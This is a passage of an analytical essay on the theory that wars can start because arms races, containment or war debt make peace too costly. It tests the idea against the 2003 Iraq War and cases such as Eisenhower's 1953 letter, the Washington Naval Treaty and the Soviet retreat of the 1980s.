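Going from 30 to 40 doubles the cost of peace. At 50, when one state adds arms, its temptation to attack grows by more than the other state can offset, and no level of arms keeps the peace.

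Fearon uses the term "war constraint" for the limit that the danger of war places on cooperation. In this example, it is the lowest level of arms at which neither state would gain by building up and attacking. Rivals can agree to give up arms they hold only to get their way in other disputes, but if they cut below the constraint, one of them will attack. The constraint depends on how much the states value conquest, how easy attack is and how much each is already spending.

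How heavily rivals must arm also depends on inspection. Coe and Vaynman point out that in Fearon's models a state can complete some arming before its rival sees it and reacts, which in effect assumes that states monitor each other imperfectly. Faster detection would let both states safely hold fewer arms, if they could get it without exposing themselves to attack.

### When a new technology makes attack easier

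In the example, easier attack makes the states poorer in peacetime and then makes peace impossible. Trager, Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe extended Fearon's model to cover what happens to the two states once they fight. They found that welfare is U-shaped as attack becomes easier. States are best off when defence is so strong that a small army deters everyone. They are worst off in the middle, where they need large armies to keep the peace and any war is long and destructive. When attack is very easy, they are somewhat better off than in the middle, although war is likely.

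Welfare recovers partly because states arm less. A slightly larger army is most useful when attack and defence are evenly matched. If attackers nearly always win, attacking matters more than having a few extra divisions, so states save the money. Wars also become shorter. Trager and his co-authors treat a war as a series of operations, each of which may end the war or lead to stalemate and another operation. When attack is easier, wars take fewer operations on average.

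A large change in technology can therefore turn a heavily armed peace into a decisive war that leaves the two states better off on average. In the example, peace was worth 80 to each state when the ease of attack was 40. If a new weapon makes peace impossible but also makes war so quick that the winner gets 170 a year instead of 120, an even chance of winning is worth 85. With a somewhat weaker weapon that made peace impossible but left the prize at 120, each state could expect only 60. The states gain only if the change is large enough to move them past the bottom of the U.

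Japan and China illustrate how easier conquest can replace indecisive war with decisive war. For more than a century after about 1467, Japanese warlords fought but none could hold much territory, until three successive leaders used new weapons and better organisation to unify the country. In China, the state of Qin used improved siege methods, among other advantages, to conquer its rivals in nine years and end a long period of warring states in 221 BC. Because both countries were fighting constantly before the change, they are weaker evidence that easier conquest can turn an armed peace into war. They also do not show that any ruler fought to save on arms.

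Trager and his co-authors urge caution about their results. Everyone is still best off when defence is strong. Governments have often overestimated how easy attack would be, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914, Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980. All three expected a quick victory and got a war of attrition. Rivals that can form a federation get the savings without a war. Trager and his co-authors suggest that unification by force may be better than a continued costly and risky peace, but only where federation is impossible.

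Even this limited conclusion needs care, because the average of 85 includes a loser who gets nothing. The model also has only two states, but a real conqueror may frighten its remaining neighbours into arming more.

### Debts and outside penalties

War debt can make peace more expensive than war even when neither side needs to keep arming. In *Borrowed Power*, Slantchev models two rivals that can borrow to enlarge their forces before they bargain. A state must repay its debt if it settles or wins, but not if it loses. In practice, defeat makes default much more likely, especially if the government falls, though it does not always cancel debts. When the Bolsheviks took power and withdrew Russia from the First World War, they repudiated £3.4 billion of its debts.

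If A has borrowed d<sub>A</sub>, B has borrowed d<sub>B</sub>, A would win with probability p and war would destroy an amount D of what they are disputing, the two fight when

(1 − p)d<sub>A</sub> + pd<sub>B</sub> > D.

The left side is the debt that the two rivals together can expect to escape by fighting. Suppose they are disputing something worth 100, war would destroy 25, each has an even chance of winning and each has borrowed 30. The winner would keep 75 and repay 30, while the loser would repay nothing, so war is worth half of 45, or 22.5, to each. To accept a settlement, each must have 22.5 left after repaying its debt, so it demands 52.5. Together they demand 105, which is more than the 100 available. If each had borrowed 20, the demands would total 95 and they could settle. They could also settle with debts of 30 if each had to repay even after a defeat.

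In this model, states that can pay for large enough forces from their own resources have no reason to borrow, and they stay at peace. Slantchev thinks the mechanism explains why wars continue better than why they start. During the First World War, the German financial secretary, Karl Helfferich, planned to pay the country's war debt with a massive indemnity from its defeated enemies, and his successor returned to the idea as late as 1917. The plan made sense only if Germany fought on and won, since an undefeated enemy would never have agreed to pay. The plan fits the theory but does not show that debt, rather than territory or hope of victory, kept Germany in the war.

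Slantchev argues that commitment problems do not drive this mechanism, because once the debts are large enough, no settlement exists that both states would accept. That is true once they have borrowed the money, but if the two rivals could bind themselves beforehand not to borrow, they would have the full 100 to share and no reason to fight. The objection to costly peace as a separate cause therefore applies here too, as does Coe's reply.

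Outsiders can also raise the cost of peace, which Coe calls "imposition". Foreign powers may impose sanctions on a country until its ruler gives in or falls. The sanctions also hurt the ruler's opponents, and any compromise that keeps him in power without his giving in leaves the sanctions in place. If a successful revolt would end them, the opponents may expect more from fighting than from any deal he offers. Coe uses this to explain the civil conflicts in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1990–91, and he notes that powerful countries often design sanctions or rewards to bring about regime change.

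### High costs and rising costs

The cost of peace can be high without rising, or rise from a low level. A state's decision about whether to fight depends on the total it expects to pay from now on. Suppose a war would cost a state 50 and end a rivalry that would otherwise last ten years. The table compares three such rivalries, ignoring discounting.

| Yearly cost of arming | First year | Ten-year total | Cheaper than war? |
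|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 40 | Yes |
| Rising by 1 each year | 4 | 85 | No |
| Falling by 1 each year until it reaches zero | 8 | 36 | Yes |

The steady and rising rivalries cost the same in the first year, but only the rising one gives the state a reason to fight. The falling rivalry costs the most at the start but the least overall. An expected rise in cost therefore affects the state's decision before it has paid any of the increase. Discounting weakens this effect, because a government that cares little about the distant future also cares little about large costs that come late.

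*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) analysed an expected build-up more fully. In its model, weapons last, so each state adds to its stock, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. Two identical states begin with nothing and keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1), which is two if an attacker needs twice the defender's arms, three if it needs one and a half times as many, and five if it needs one and a quarter times as many. For any m above 1, the race eventually stops, and so does the expense of building. As m approaches 1, the race becomes endless, as Kant expected.

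In a second version, a state's chance of winning rises gradually with its share of the arms. Two identical states then either build up to a stable level or fight at the start because they foresee that the build-up will cost more than it is worth. They are more likely to fight at once when attack is easy or when they care more about gaining territory, because both raise the stable level.

This result makes it hard to blame a war on a long and costly arms race. If both governments had foreseen the whole cost, they would have fought at the start or not at all. Money already spent gives neither government a reason to fight, because war cannot recover it. A war that follows years of arms racing therefore needs some further explanation.

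A state may learn that a rivalry will cost more than it expected. Suppose it expects to pay 4 a year for ten years and keeps the peace because a war would cost 50. After five years, it learns that each of the remaining five will cost 12. Continuing the rivalry will now cost 60 instead of 20, so war is cheaper. The state might raise its estimate because a rival unexpectedly develops a new weapon, an ally that had shared the expense is lost, or the rivalry now seems likely to last much longer than anyone had thought.

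Fearon finds that if one state can build faster than the other, both may at first build without any risk of war. The danger comes later, when each has to guess whether the other will keep building. If one state wants territory and the other only wants to be safe, the race may also end in war, though Fearon's results suggest this is not very likely.

When costs rise for only one of the rivals, it is hard to tell whether that state fights to save money or because it fears decline. A state that can no longer afford to keep up expects higher costs if it stays in the race and a weaker position if it drops out. To attribute a war to the rising cost of peace, a historian would need to show what the government expected the rivalry to cost in later years and whether that estimate had risen before it decided to fight.

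## The Iraq War of 2003 as a test case

Coe argues that the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to escape the rising cost of peace. Twelve years earlier, an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. The Americans then contained him with economic sanctions, weapons inspections, forces based nearby, no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq, and occasional air strikes. Coe had worked in the American defence community, and he thought no published explanation of the war matched the discussions he had heard among policy advisers in Washington before it began.

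### How the model works

In Coe's model, the United States and Iraq repeatedly divide the issues they dispute, such as influence over neighbouring states, control of the region's oil and the treatment of Iraq's own people. In each period, the United States first decides whether to contain Iraq. It then either attacks or offers a settlement, and Iraq either accepts the offer or goes to war. If Iraq accepts, it also decides whether to try to acquire nuclear weapons. Before the next period, chance determines whether the attempt succeeds and whether the Americans detect it. A war ends the game with a complete victory for one side.

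The table shows how containment and Iraqi nuclear weapons would change the situation.

| | No containment | Containment | Iraq has nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chance of winning a war | In between | Highest | Lowest |
| Cost of a war to each side | In between | Lowest | Highest |
| Chance that an Iraqi attempt to get the weapons succeeds | High | Low | Already succeeded |
| Chance that the Americans detect an attempt | Low | Higher | Does not apply |
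| Cost of staying at peace | None | Both sides pay in every period | None |

Containment therefore gives the Americans time and makes war cheaper if they decide to fight. Coe leaves out any effort to contain Iraq once it has nuclear weapons, but he thinks including the cost of that effort would only strengthen his conclusion.

### What Coe assumes about Iraq

The model allows several outcomes, so Coe adds four assumptions to fit it to the facts. The safest assumption is that Iraq, if left alone, would work on nuclear weapons and would not start a war. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War badly, so it had almost nothing to gain from another war, and it had been close to mastering nuclear technology when the Gulf War began.

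Coe also assumes that the United States would rather fight than let Iraq pursue the weapons freely. For a patient United States, this is roughly true if the weapons would reduce its chance of victory by more than the American cost of a war fought now plus Iraq's cost of a war fought once it had the weapons. Coe's evidence is that the United States had earlier risked war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. This is weak support, because the United States did not fight North Korea. Before the invasion, the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt argued that it would be better to deter a nuclear-armed Iraq than to fight it.

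The third assumption is that without containment Iraq would accept any deal the Americans could offer and then cheat on it. As in Coe and Vaynman's treaty model, cheating is tempting when a secret attempt has a fair chance of success and a failed one would probably go unnoticed. Coe has good reason to think the Americans would have detected few attempts. Before 1991, Iraq had come close to a bomb without American intelligence or international inspectors noticing. Even after years of work in Iraq, inspectors learned of major parts of its weapons programmes only because the director, a relative of Saddam, defected after a family quarrel.

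Finally, Coe assumes that containment worked well enough to leave Iraq with little to gain from trying to build a nuclear weapon. After a decade of containment, Iraq still had none. In 2002, when inspectors had been absent for four years, American intelligence estimated that Iraq was five to seven years away from one. It was actually further away, because it had set its programmes aside, hoping to get the sanctions lifted.

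Under these assumptions, the United States will neither tolerate an Iraqi nuclear programme nor try to buy it off, so it must contain Iraq or fight. Either way, Iraq gets only what it would expect from a war, so the United States prefers whichever option wastes less in total. That total includes Iraq's costs, because Iraq needs a better offer to stay at peace when it is suffering under sanctions. The two states therefore fight when containment costs more than war, which is the general condition for a costly-peace war. Otherwise containment continues, and Iraq keeps trying to get the weapons with little hope of success.

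This account differs from a preventive-war explanation in assuming that containment worked. If officials believed containment was working, they had little reason to fear that Iraq would soon be stronger, and the cost of containment was the main argument for invading. If they doubted it, they could have invaded for fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons even if containment had cost little.

### How the two costs changed

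Coe divides the costs of containment and of war into the same six components and judges how each changed between 1991 and 2003.

| Component | Cost of containment | Expected cost of war |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Rose modestly, as terrorists threatened American troops in the region | Fell, as Iraq's army decayed and American forces improved |
| Economic | Rose, as oil became dearer and foreign competitors took Iraqi trade | Fell, because Iraq's economy had less left to damage |
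| Humanitarian | Rose, as Iraqis became poorer under sanctions | Fell, because a war would be shorter and Iraqis had less to lose |
| Diplomatic | Rose, as other governments stopped supporting sanctions | Changed little |
| Political | Rose, as sanctions came to look like persecution of Muslims | Rose somewhat, for similar reasons and because Iran might gain influence |
| Security | Rose, with Iraqi support for terrorism and the fear that terrorists might get its weapons | Fell, because Iraq was less able to spread the war to Israel |

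These trends are judged rather than measured. For the costs of containment, Coe relies heavily on a 2002 book by Kenneth Pollack, who advocated the war. He replies that the measures were on public record and that any regular newspaper reader would have known most of their costs. This is a fair defence of the list of costs, but it gives weaker support to the claim that all six rose. The diplomatic trend is the best supported, because it was visible in disputes in the United Nations Security Council. Supporters of containment, writing while it was in force, thought any alternative would take more lives, money and political capital.

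The two columns are also connected, because sanctions ruined Iraq's army and economy, which made a war look easier. More effective containment therefore made invasion more attractive. Some of the apparent fall in the cost of war is damage that containment had already done, which is hardly a saving in the ordinary sense. For example, a family that sanctions had impoverished had less left to lose in a war.

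Coe traces much of the rising cost of containment to the hardship of Iraqi families. Most people abroad blamed the sanctions for it, and governments became less willing to enforce them. This affected American officials even if they cared little about Iraqi families, because they had to work harder for every vote in the Security Council.

### What the war was expected to cost

Even if containment was becoming more expensive and war cheaper, containment may never have cost more than war. To compare the two costs, Coe uses two economic studies that he considers reasonably comprehensive and based on information available before the invasion. William Nordhaus estimated in late 2002 that a war would cost between about $100 billion and $2 trillion. Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that war would cost $100 billion to $870 billion and containment $300 billion to $700 billion.

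On the second set of figures, the United States might have saved as much as $600 billion by invading or lost as much as $570 billion. With Nordhaus's highest figure for war, the possible loss rises to $1.7 trillion. These overlapping ranges show that an official could reasonably have believed that containment cost more than war, but not that it did, or that the officials who chose war believed it. Neither study assigns a dollar value to the diplomatic and political costs, which are central to Coe's explanation of why containment was failing.

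The economist Alan Krueger dismissed such estimates as "little more than educated guessing". Coe answers that wide disagreement among experts means that the beliefs of those in power mattered most. That is reasonable, but his argument then depends on evidence of what those leaders believed. Coe shows that senior members of the Bush administration had called for war before they took office, and that every administration since the Gulf War had eventually decided that Iraq's government had to be removed. But he cites no internal document that weighs the cost of containment against the cost of war.

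In March 2003, the economists Davis, Murphy and Topel compared the cost of containing Iraq with the cost of a war. They estimated that containment cost up to $19 billion a year, and assumed a real interest rate of 2 per cent and a 3 per cent chance each year that Iraq's regime would become harmless without a war. This gives containment a total expected cost of 19/(0.02 + 0.03), or $380 billion. They expected a war to cost $125 billion, so war seemed much cheaper.

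The answer depends heavily on how long Saddam was likely to last. If the yearly chance of a harmless regime replacing his had been 13 per cent, the same calculation would have put the cost of containment at about $127 billion, almost exactly the expected cost of the war. The paper's 2006 revision also assumed that an Iraq under Saddam would raise the yearly chance of a major terrorist attack by 4 percentage points, or about one extra attack every 25 years. Marginal Revolution's *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006), a comment on an economics blog, praised the paper as serious work but very much doubted this assumption.

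### Why the war came in 2003

Immediately after the Gulf War, the American government thought a second war would cost more than containment. It expected to need containment only briefly because it believed Iraq's generals would soon overthrow Saddam, and it used sanctions partly to encourage them.

In Coe's model of how outside penalties can provoke a revolt, a ruler who will not give in faces one when the cost of the sanctions, multiplied by the rebels' chance of winning, is greater than the cost of the revolt. If the sanctions cost Iraq 40 and a revolt would cost 10, the rebels need a better than one-in-four chance of winning. An outside power can therefore provoke a revolt even when the rebels are weak, if its sanctions are severe enough, and it has more reason to do so when containment is expensive.

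There were eight serious attempts to remove Saddam between 1991 and 1999, all of which failed. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is known to have been involved in two of them. By 1996 he had broken or expelled every opposition group inside Iraq that the CIA supported. In 1998 Congress still voted almost $100 million for his overthrow. In 2002 the CIA's director reportedly gave a new covert programme a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, an estimate Coe considers far too high.

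Each failed coup made it more likely that the United States would have to pay for containment indefinitely. Davis, Murphy and Topel calculate that if the yearly chance of a harmless regime emerging drops from 13 to 3 per cent, the total cost of containment triples, even if the yearly cost stays the same. This is the best-supported part of Coe's explanation, because the failed coups are documented and bear directly on how long containment would have to last.

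Sanctions were failing too. In 1996 the United Nations agreed to let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other supplies under the Oil-for-Food programme. Iraq could choose the buyers, and it used the contracts to win over France, Russia and China, three of the Security Council's five permanent members. As the Council divided, Iraq's neighbours began to trade with it illegally. In 2001 the new Bush administration proposed "smart sanctions", which would have freed most civilian trade in return for stricter control of the rest. The proposal failed twice in the Council because its incentives could not match the profits of smuggling.

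Coe thinks the United States could have continued containment alone, by paying Iraq's neighbours for their lost trade and by forcing Iraq to comply. He therefore disagrees with some advocates of the war, who claimed that containment had become impossible. Continuing alone would have been extremely expensive, though, and with no coup in prospect, the expense would have had no obvious end.

According to Coe, it was clear by 1999, four years before the invasion, that hopes for a coup had collapsed and the cost of effective containment had risen steeply. He attributes the delay to public opinion. American leaders had long believed the public would not support an unprovoked war, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed that. The administration then connected Iraq with terrorism in its public case for war.

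Coe's explanation of the timing, that public resistance to war fell after the attacks of 2001, is plausible, but it isn't part of his model, which treats the United States as a single decision-maker. He could have counted public resistance as a cost of war that fell sharply in 2001. Instead, his table shows the political cost of war rising, especially after the attacks. A theory that explains the choice between war and peace by their costs should include the change that he thinks finally made the war possible.

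The attacks also made officials worry more that terrorists might obtain Iraqi weapons, and Coe counts this fear as a security cost of containment. But a government that invades to keep weapons from terrorists has a preventive motive. If every danger of leaving Saddam in power counts as a cost of peace, almost any explanation of the war becomes a version of Coe's.

### Rival explanations

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, argue that the United States fought mainly to prevent a suspected nuclear programme from succeeding. In their model, a state that invests in new weapons has to wait for them, so its rival has time to attack first. If the rival could see every attempt, its threat to attack would always deter the investment, and there would be no war. If the rival might miss an attempt, it has to decide whether to attack on suspicion and may attack a state that has no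 programme.

As a simplified example, suppose the United States would lose 10 from a preventive war and 50 from Iraq getting nuclear weapons. It should attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that Iraq will otherwise get them. If it would lose 1,000 from Iraq getting the weapons, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. Debs and Monteiro think the 2001 attacks changed this calculation by making an Iraqi bomb seem more dangerous and by weakening officials' trust that intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time. They also argue that the United States did not attack North Korea because North Korea could have inflicted enormous damage with conventional weapons.

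This account accepts that invading looked cheap but rejects Coe's assumption that containment had settled the nuclear question. Coe replies to an earlier version of it in two ways. First, Iraq's secrecy and the weakness of its promises were not new. In the early 1990s, inspectors had caught Iraq hiding weapons equipment, but the United States did not invade, even though it had broad international support for air strikes. Second, weapons and laboratories are physical objects that Iraq could have let inspectors see at any time. When American forces gathered in the region in 2002, Iraq readmitted inspectors and cooperated more fully than it had in years. Coe thinks the administration ignored the results because it had already decided to stop paying for containment.

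His first reply is less effective against Debs and Monteiro than it seems, because they rely on fears that grew after 2001. The second is stronger. A guest post on Duck of Minerva, the blog that hosted their argument, makes the related point that inspections make a nuclear programme more expensive to pursue, which makes a promise not to pursue one more credible. It adds that Saddam took credible steps to reopen talks just before the fighting and that the administration ignored them. But inspectors could not rule out a later attempt, and Debs and Monteiro stress that American officials were unsure whether Iraq was building weapons.

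Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström explain why Iraq might have stayed secretive even though it had little to hide. As Coe describes their account, Saddam wanted enemies such as Iran to believe that he might still have chemical or biological weapons, so he could not clearly show the Americans that he had none. Coe replies that Saddam would have preferred a possible war with Iran to certain defeat by the United States. Coe's reply is convincing if Saddam knew that an invasion was coming. But according to Debs and Monteiro, he hoped that Russia or France would prevent one, or that casualties would turn the American public against it.

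David Lake accepts much of this reasoning in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* but thinks it leaves out the errors that led to war. In his reply to Debs and Monteiro, he argues that almost everyone in the administration was wrongly convinced that Iraq was developing weapons, and that officials acted on this belief. He adds that they defined success as removing Saddam and failed to consider the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. Debs and Monteiro answer that such errors were not necessary for the war, since many people outside the administration supported it.

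Lake's point about the cost of governing Iraq is especially damaging to Coe's account. A government can go to war to save money even if its estimate of the cost is wrong, as long as it made an estimate. But if officials left out the cost of governing Iraq, the largest expense, because they had already decided on war, the expected saving may have been a justification for the decision rather than its cause.

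Two events could have distinguished Coe's theory from that of Debs and Monteiro, but neither happened. If inspectors had confirmed early in 2003 that Iraq had no programmes, Coe believes the United States would still have invaded, whereas the main motive in Debs and Monteiro's account would have been much weaker. If other countries had offered to pay for containment, Coe's theory would predict peace, but officials who feared a hidden bomb might still have attacked. Coe notes that the United States could have expected some generosity from other countries after the 2001 attacks. A government concerned mainly with the expense would have had good reason to seek that help before choosing war. In May 2002, the Security Council did adopt a form of smart sanctions, but without the anti-smuggling measures essential to the original plan.

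The evidence supports Coe's claims that containment was becoming harder to sustain, that a coup no longer offered a cheap way out, and that many officials expected a fairly easy war. It does not show that they went to war to save the cost of containment, and Coe calls his own evidence "by no means conclusive". Stieb (2019), in *The Regime Change Consensus*, also looks for the origins of the invasion in the containment policy that followed the Gulf War. But a link between that policy's failure and the war does not by itself show whether cost, fear or a settled wish to remove Saddam mattered most.

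### What the war turned out to cost

By 2006, Davis, Murphy and Topel had raised their estimate of the cost of the war from $125 billion to between $410 billion and $630 billion. Bilmes and Stiglitz (2006), in *The Economic Costs of the Iraq War*, put it at more than $1 trillion. Another economist, Scott Wallsten, estimated that the war had already cost about $500 billion and would cost as much again. The two higher totals leave out any benefits of the war, according to *cost of iraq war* (2006), a blog survey of these estimates. Even so, a cost above $1 trillion is at least $300 billion more than the highest estimate for containment that Coe cites. American troops stayed in Iraq for years after these studies appeared.

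Coe is right that costs discovered later cannot explain the decision to invade, but they do affect how far the estimates he calls pre-war can be trusted. He says the wide range he takes from Davis, Murphy and Topel uses only information available before the war. The range comes from their 2006 paper, however, not from the version that appeared as the war began. By 2006 they had seen three years of occupation, and hindsight may have influenced which possibilities they took seriously.

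Before the invasion, Nordhaus published a range of cost estimates that reached $2 trillion, so a much more expensive war was foreseeable. Coe acknowledges that the administration silenced officials who warned of a high cost, and he treats this as part of its effort to sell the war. But a government seriously asking whether war would be cheaper than containment would have needed those warnings.

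## What other states did when competition became too expensive

Coe admits that finding the main cause of any war is "a black art", but he suggests three things a historian should show before blaming a war on the cost of peace. First, the rivals had some way to manage their distrust without fighting, so that continued peace would not have involved much secrecy or a large shift in power. Second, peace was wasteful for the two sides together, not just disappointing to one that wanted better terms. Third, war offered a better way to end the waste than any deal could. Coe concedes that most wars follow heavy spending on arms, so cost will seem to have played some part in nearly all of them.

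In practice, this means asking whether leaders spoke of the cost, whether fear of decline explains their choice equally well, and how much of the country's output the rivalry was taking. Roughly, if the future is discounted as in the earlier estimate for world military spending (δ = 0.95), a rivalry that takes 4 per cent of output every year has a future cost of about three quarters of a year's output, and one that takes 14 per cent has a future cost of more than two and a half years' output.

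### Eisenhower and the endless arms race

Few documents show a leader coming as close to stating the costly-peace argument as Eisenhower's letter to Dulles of September 1953. Dulles had proposed a "spectacular effort" to relax tensions with the Soviet Union. Eisenhower replied that if the Soviet leaders refused international control of nuclear weapons, the United States would have to assume they were thinking of using them, and be ready at every moment to do the Soviet Union more damage than it could do in return. He feared that the endless expense would lead towards war or dictatorship. If it did, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

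The expense he had in mind was large. The Korean War had raised defence spending to nearly 14 per cent of American output, according to the history website Clio, and defence took almost 70 per cent of the national budget when Eisenhower took office, according to the National Park Service. Some of this paid for the fighting in Korea, which had stopped in July 1953, so the peacetime rivalry cost less. The word "propitious" also points to the preventive motive mixed with his complaint about cost, because timing matters most to a government that expects its advantage to shrink.

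One reason Eisenhower did not attack is that he found a cheaper way to compete. States in Slantchev's model lack this option because they must either pay a fixed price for arms or fight. In October 1953 his administration adopted the New Look, a strategy to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. It relied more on nuclear weapons, which cost much less than large armies, and also on allies, covert operations and offers to negotiate. Dulles explained the change in a January 1954 speech, excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation*, and warned that keeping American troops permanently in Korea, Europe and elsewhere could lead to "practical bankruptcy". Over the following years, defence spending fell as a share of both the budget and national output.

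Eisenhower also thought a nuclear war would defeat its own purpose. In *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1954), a reporter asked him about suggestions of preventive war, some from people in high places. He answered that the term ought to mean a quick police action that avoids a much greater disaster later. A war that left several cities in ruins could not meet that description. He said he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed such a war, although he had raised the question himself eleven months earlier. He added that there were also moral and political objections, but he saw no point in listing them when the idea was already absurd.

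Government papers of the time show that officials reached the same conclusion and did expect the American position to get worse. A secret draft policy by the National Security Council (1954) predicted that within about five years the Soviet Union would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States. It found only two ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, agreement or large-scale military action, and ruled out starting such action as unacceptable to the United States and its major allies. The allies' view mattered because they supplied the bases for American bombers. One passage, which the planners left in brackets, warned that Soviet leaders might strike first if they thought an American attack was coming.

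The draft instead called for strong forces "for an indefinite period" and hoped for a long armed truce. A National Security Council report from near the end of the decade still described preventive war as not "an acceptable course". So the United States, while it was the stronger side, expected both a heavy cost and a relative decline, and it kept paying for more than thirty years. The case fits the theory's condition for peace, since a nuclear war would have cost more than even a very expensive deterrent. It also shows that a leader's complaints about cost reveal little about what he will do. In *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security*, Eisenhower (1953) had told the country about the burden of defence to win support for a budget.

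### Wars in which cost may have mattered

Coe offers the American War of Independence as a case in which the waste came from taxation rather than arms. After 1763, Britain wanted the colonists to help pay for its empire. The colonists were good at avoiding taxes by smuggling or moving to the frontier, so higher taxes would have pushed them into less productive work and left less wealth for both sides to share. Most of the colonies' wealth also lay in the future, in land not yet cleared or farmed. A war in the 1770s could destroy little of that wealth, but taxes and limits on settlement could slow its growth for generations. A hypothetical economy that grows at 2.8 per cent a year instead of 3 will be about 9 per cent smaller after fifty years.

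Coe concludes that no tax could both satisfy Britain and leave the colonists better off than a war of independence. He infers this from how the colonists behaved and does not estimate either cost directly. Jack Rakove, Andrew Rutten and Barry Weingast argue instead that the war came about because Britain broke a long tradition of leaving the colonies alone, which made the colonists fear that it could not commit to staying out of their affairs. Coe objects that the two sides could have compromised, for example by listing the activities that Britain was allowed to tax, and that each could have enforced the bargain by threatening war.

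His objection is reasonable, but his own account has a similar weakness. It depends on very fast colonial growth, which would also have made the colonies harder to defeat with every decade and so given Britain a preventive reason to fight early. By Coe's own requirements, a case with such a large shift in power is poor evidence that cost was decisive.

In the 1990s the historian Niall Ferguson argued that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because its government could not raise enough money to keep up with France and Russia. The imperial government relied mainly on customs duties and taxes on consumption, because the member states guarded their right to tax incomes. The parties in parliament could not agree on who should pay for a larger army. Germany therefore spent about 4 per cent of its output on defence, a smaller share than France or Russia, although its economy could have supported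 more.

Germany's military burden was light by Cold War standards, and the limit on it was political. The limit was not absolute, since parliament approved a special levy on wealth in 1913 to pay for a larger army. Russia was also expanding its army and expected to finish in about 1917. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, argued for a preventive war before Russia was ready. Ferguson's account explains why he had reason to do so.

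Ferguson concluded that Germany might have felt safe enough to avoid war if it had spent more on its army. In a costly-peace war, by contrast, heavier spending makes peace less attractive. His argument is still relevant to the cost of competing, because a government that cannot get its citizens to pay for an arms race will expect to lose it.

In Israel in 1967, the cost of waiting was much more immediate. In May, Egypt moved its army into the Sinai peninsula, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and calling them up took workers and vehicles away from farms, factories and transport. The government waited while it sought diplomatic help, then attacked on 5 June. A country can bear this expense for a few weeks but not for long. If mobilisation cost a tenth of output for as long as it lasted, a month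 of it would cost less than 1 per cent of a year's output, but a full year would cost 10 per cent.

Egypt had a large standing army and could have waited longer, so Israeli leaders had good reason to talk about the strain. The expense explains why they could not wait indefinitely, but it explains the attack less well, because sending the reservists home would also have ended the expense. The government kept them mobilised because it feared an Egyptian attack. It also expected to gain a great deal by striking first, and its aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground on the morning of the attack. The victory ended the mobilisation but not the rivalry, and in the following years defence took a larger share of Israel's output than before the war.

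The attacks on Iran may be the most recent example. Israel attacked in June 2025, the United States joined in, bombing three nuclear sites, and further attacks followed in 2026. The circumstances clearly resemble those in Iraq. For years, Israel and the United States had tried to contain Iran with sanctions, sabotage, missile defences and forces in the region, with no obvious end date. War had also come to look less dangerous. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's own air defences.

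Even so, the costly-peace explanation is weaker here than it is for Iraq. The two governments justified the 2025 attacks mainly as prevention, citing how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon. Containing Iran took a very small share of American output. The attacks also left Iran's government in power, so its enemies still had to watch it and defend against it. An attack with a one-in-five chance of ending a rivalry saves money only if ending the rivalry would save more than five times what the attack costs. When one round of bombing leads to another, the bombing becomes part of the cost of competing. A government that fears a rival's nuclear weapon may still think an attack worthwhile because it values even a few years' delay.

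Coe lists several other possible cases, which he describes as speculative. When two heirs claim a throne, they could divide the kingdom, but each half would then need its own army. If one large army is cheaper than two small ones, a war for the whole kingdom may cost less than a permanent division. Coe also wonders whether the United States and the Soviet Union encouraged some civil wars so that they could stop paying to support rival groups in the same country. Finally, he wonders whether victims of piracy and raiding fought because of their losses.

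### Races that ended without war

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they were reluctant to pay for. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington that set the ratio of their fleets of large warships at 5:5:3. They also agreed to scrap many ships and to build almost no new battleships for ten years. France and Italy accepted smaller fleets.

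Japan had the strongest reason to worry about expense. It was spending nearly a third of the government's budget, or roughly 3 per cent of national output, on its navy. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, told his colleagues that Japan could not afford a war with the United States and should avoid one. Fear of decline explains equally well why he accepted the treaty. The United States could have built far more ships than Japan if the race had continued, so a fixed ratio of three to five protected Japan from falling further behind. In this case a state that expected to decline signed a treaty instead of attacking.

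The American navy cost only about 1 per cent of national output, but Congress was reluctant to keep paying for it in peacetime. An arms race can therefore become too expensive for politicians to support long before it strains the economy. The Washington Naval Treaty saved money for more than a decade, though some of the competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

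The Soviet Union of the 1980s carried a much heavier burden. Western estimates put its defence spending at around 15 per cent of output or more, although Soviet prices make any figure uncertain. On the rough scale above, the future cost of the rivalry equalled nearly three years of output. In 1986 Gorbachev privately told the other Soviet leaders that the country would lose a new round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of what it could do. In December 1988 he announced that the army would shrink by half a million men. Soviet troops left Afghanistan by February 1989, and later that year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

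The Soviet Union was also declining, but it did not attack the West while it still could, partly because it had nuclear weapons. They made such a war suicidal. They also made retreat much safer, because no army was likely to invade the Soviet Union even after it gave up Eastern Europe. Germany in 1914 had no comparable way to protect itself as it fell behind.

Scholars disagree about how much of the retreat cost explains. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give most weight to economic decline, while others emphasise Gorbachev's own ideas about security. The timing gives the second view some support, because defence had also been a heavy burden under Leonid Brezhnev, and he had kept spending. The high cost probably made retreat attractive to any Soviet leader, but choosing it took a leader who thought the country could be safe with less defence spending.

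### What the statistics show

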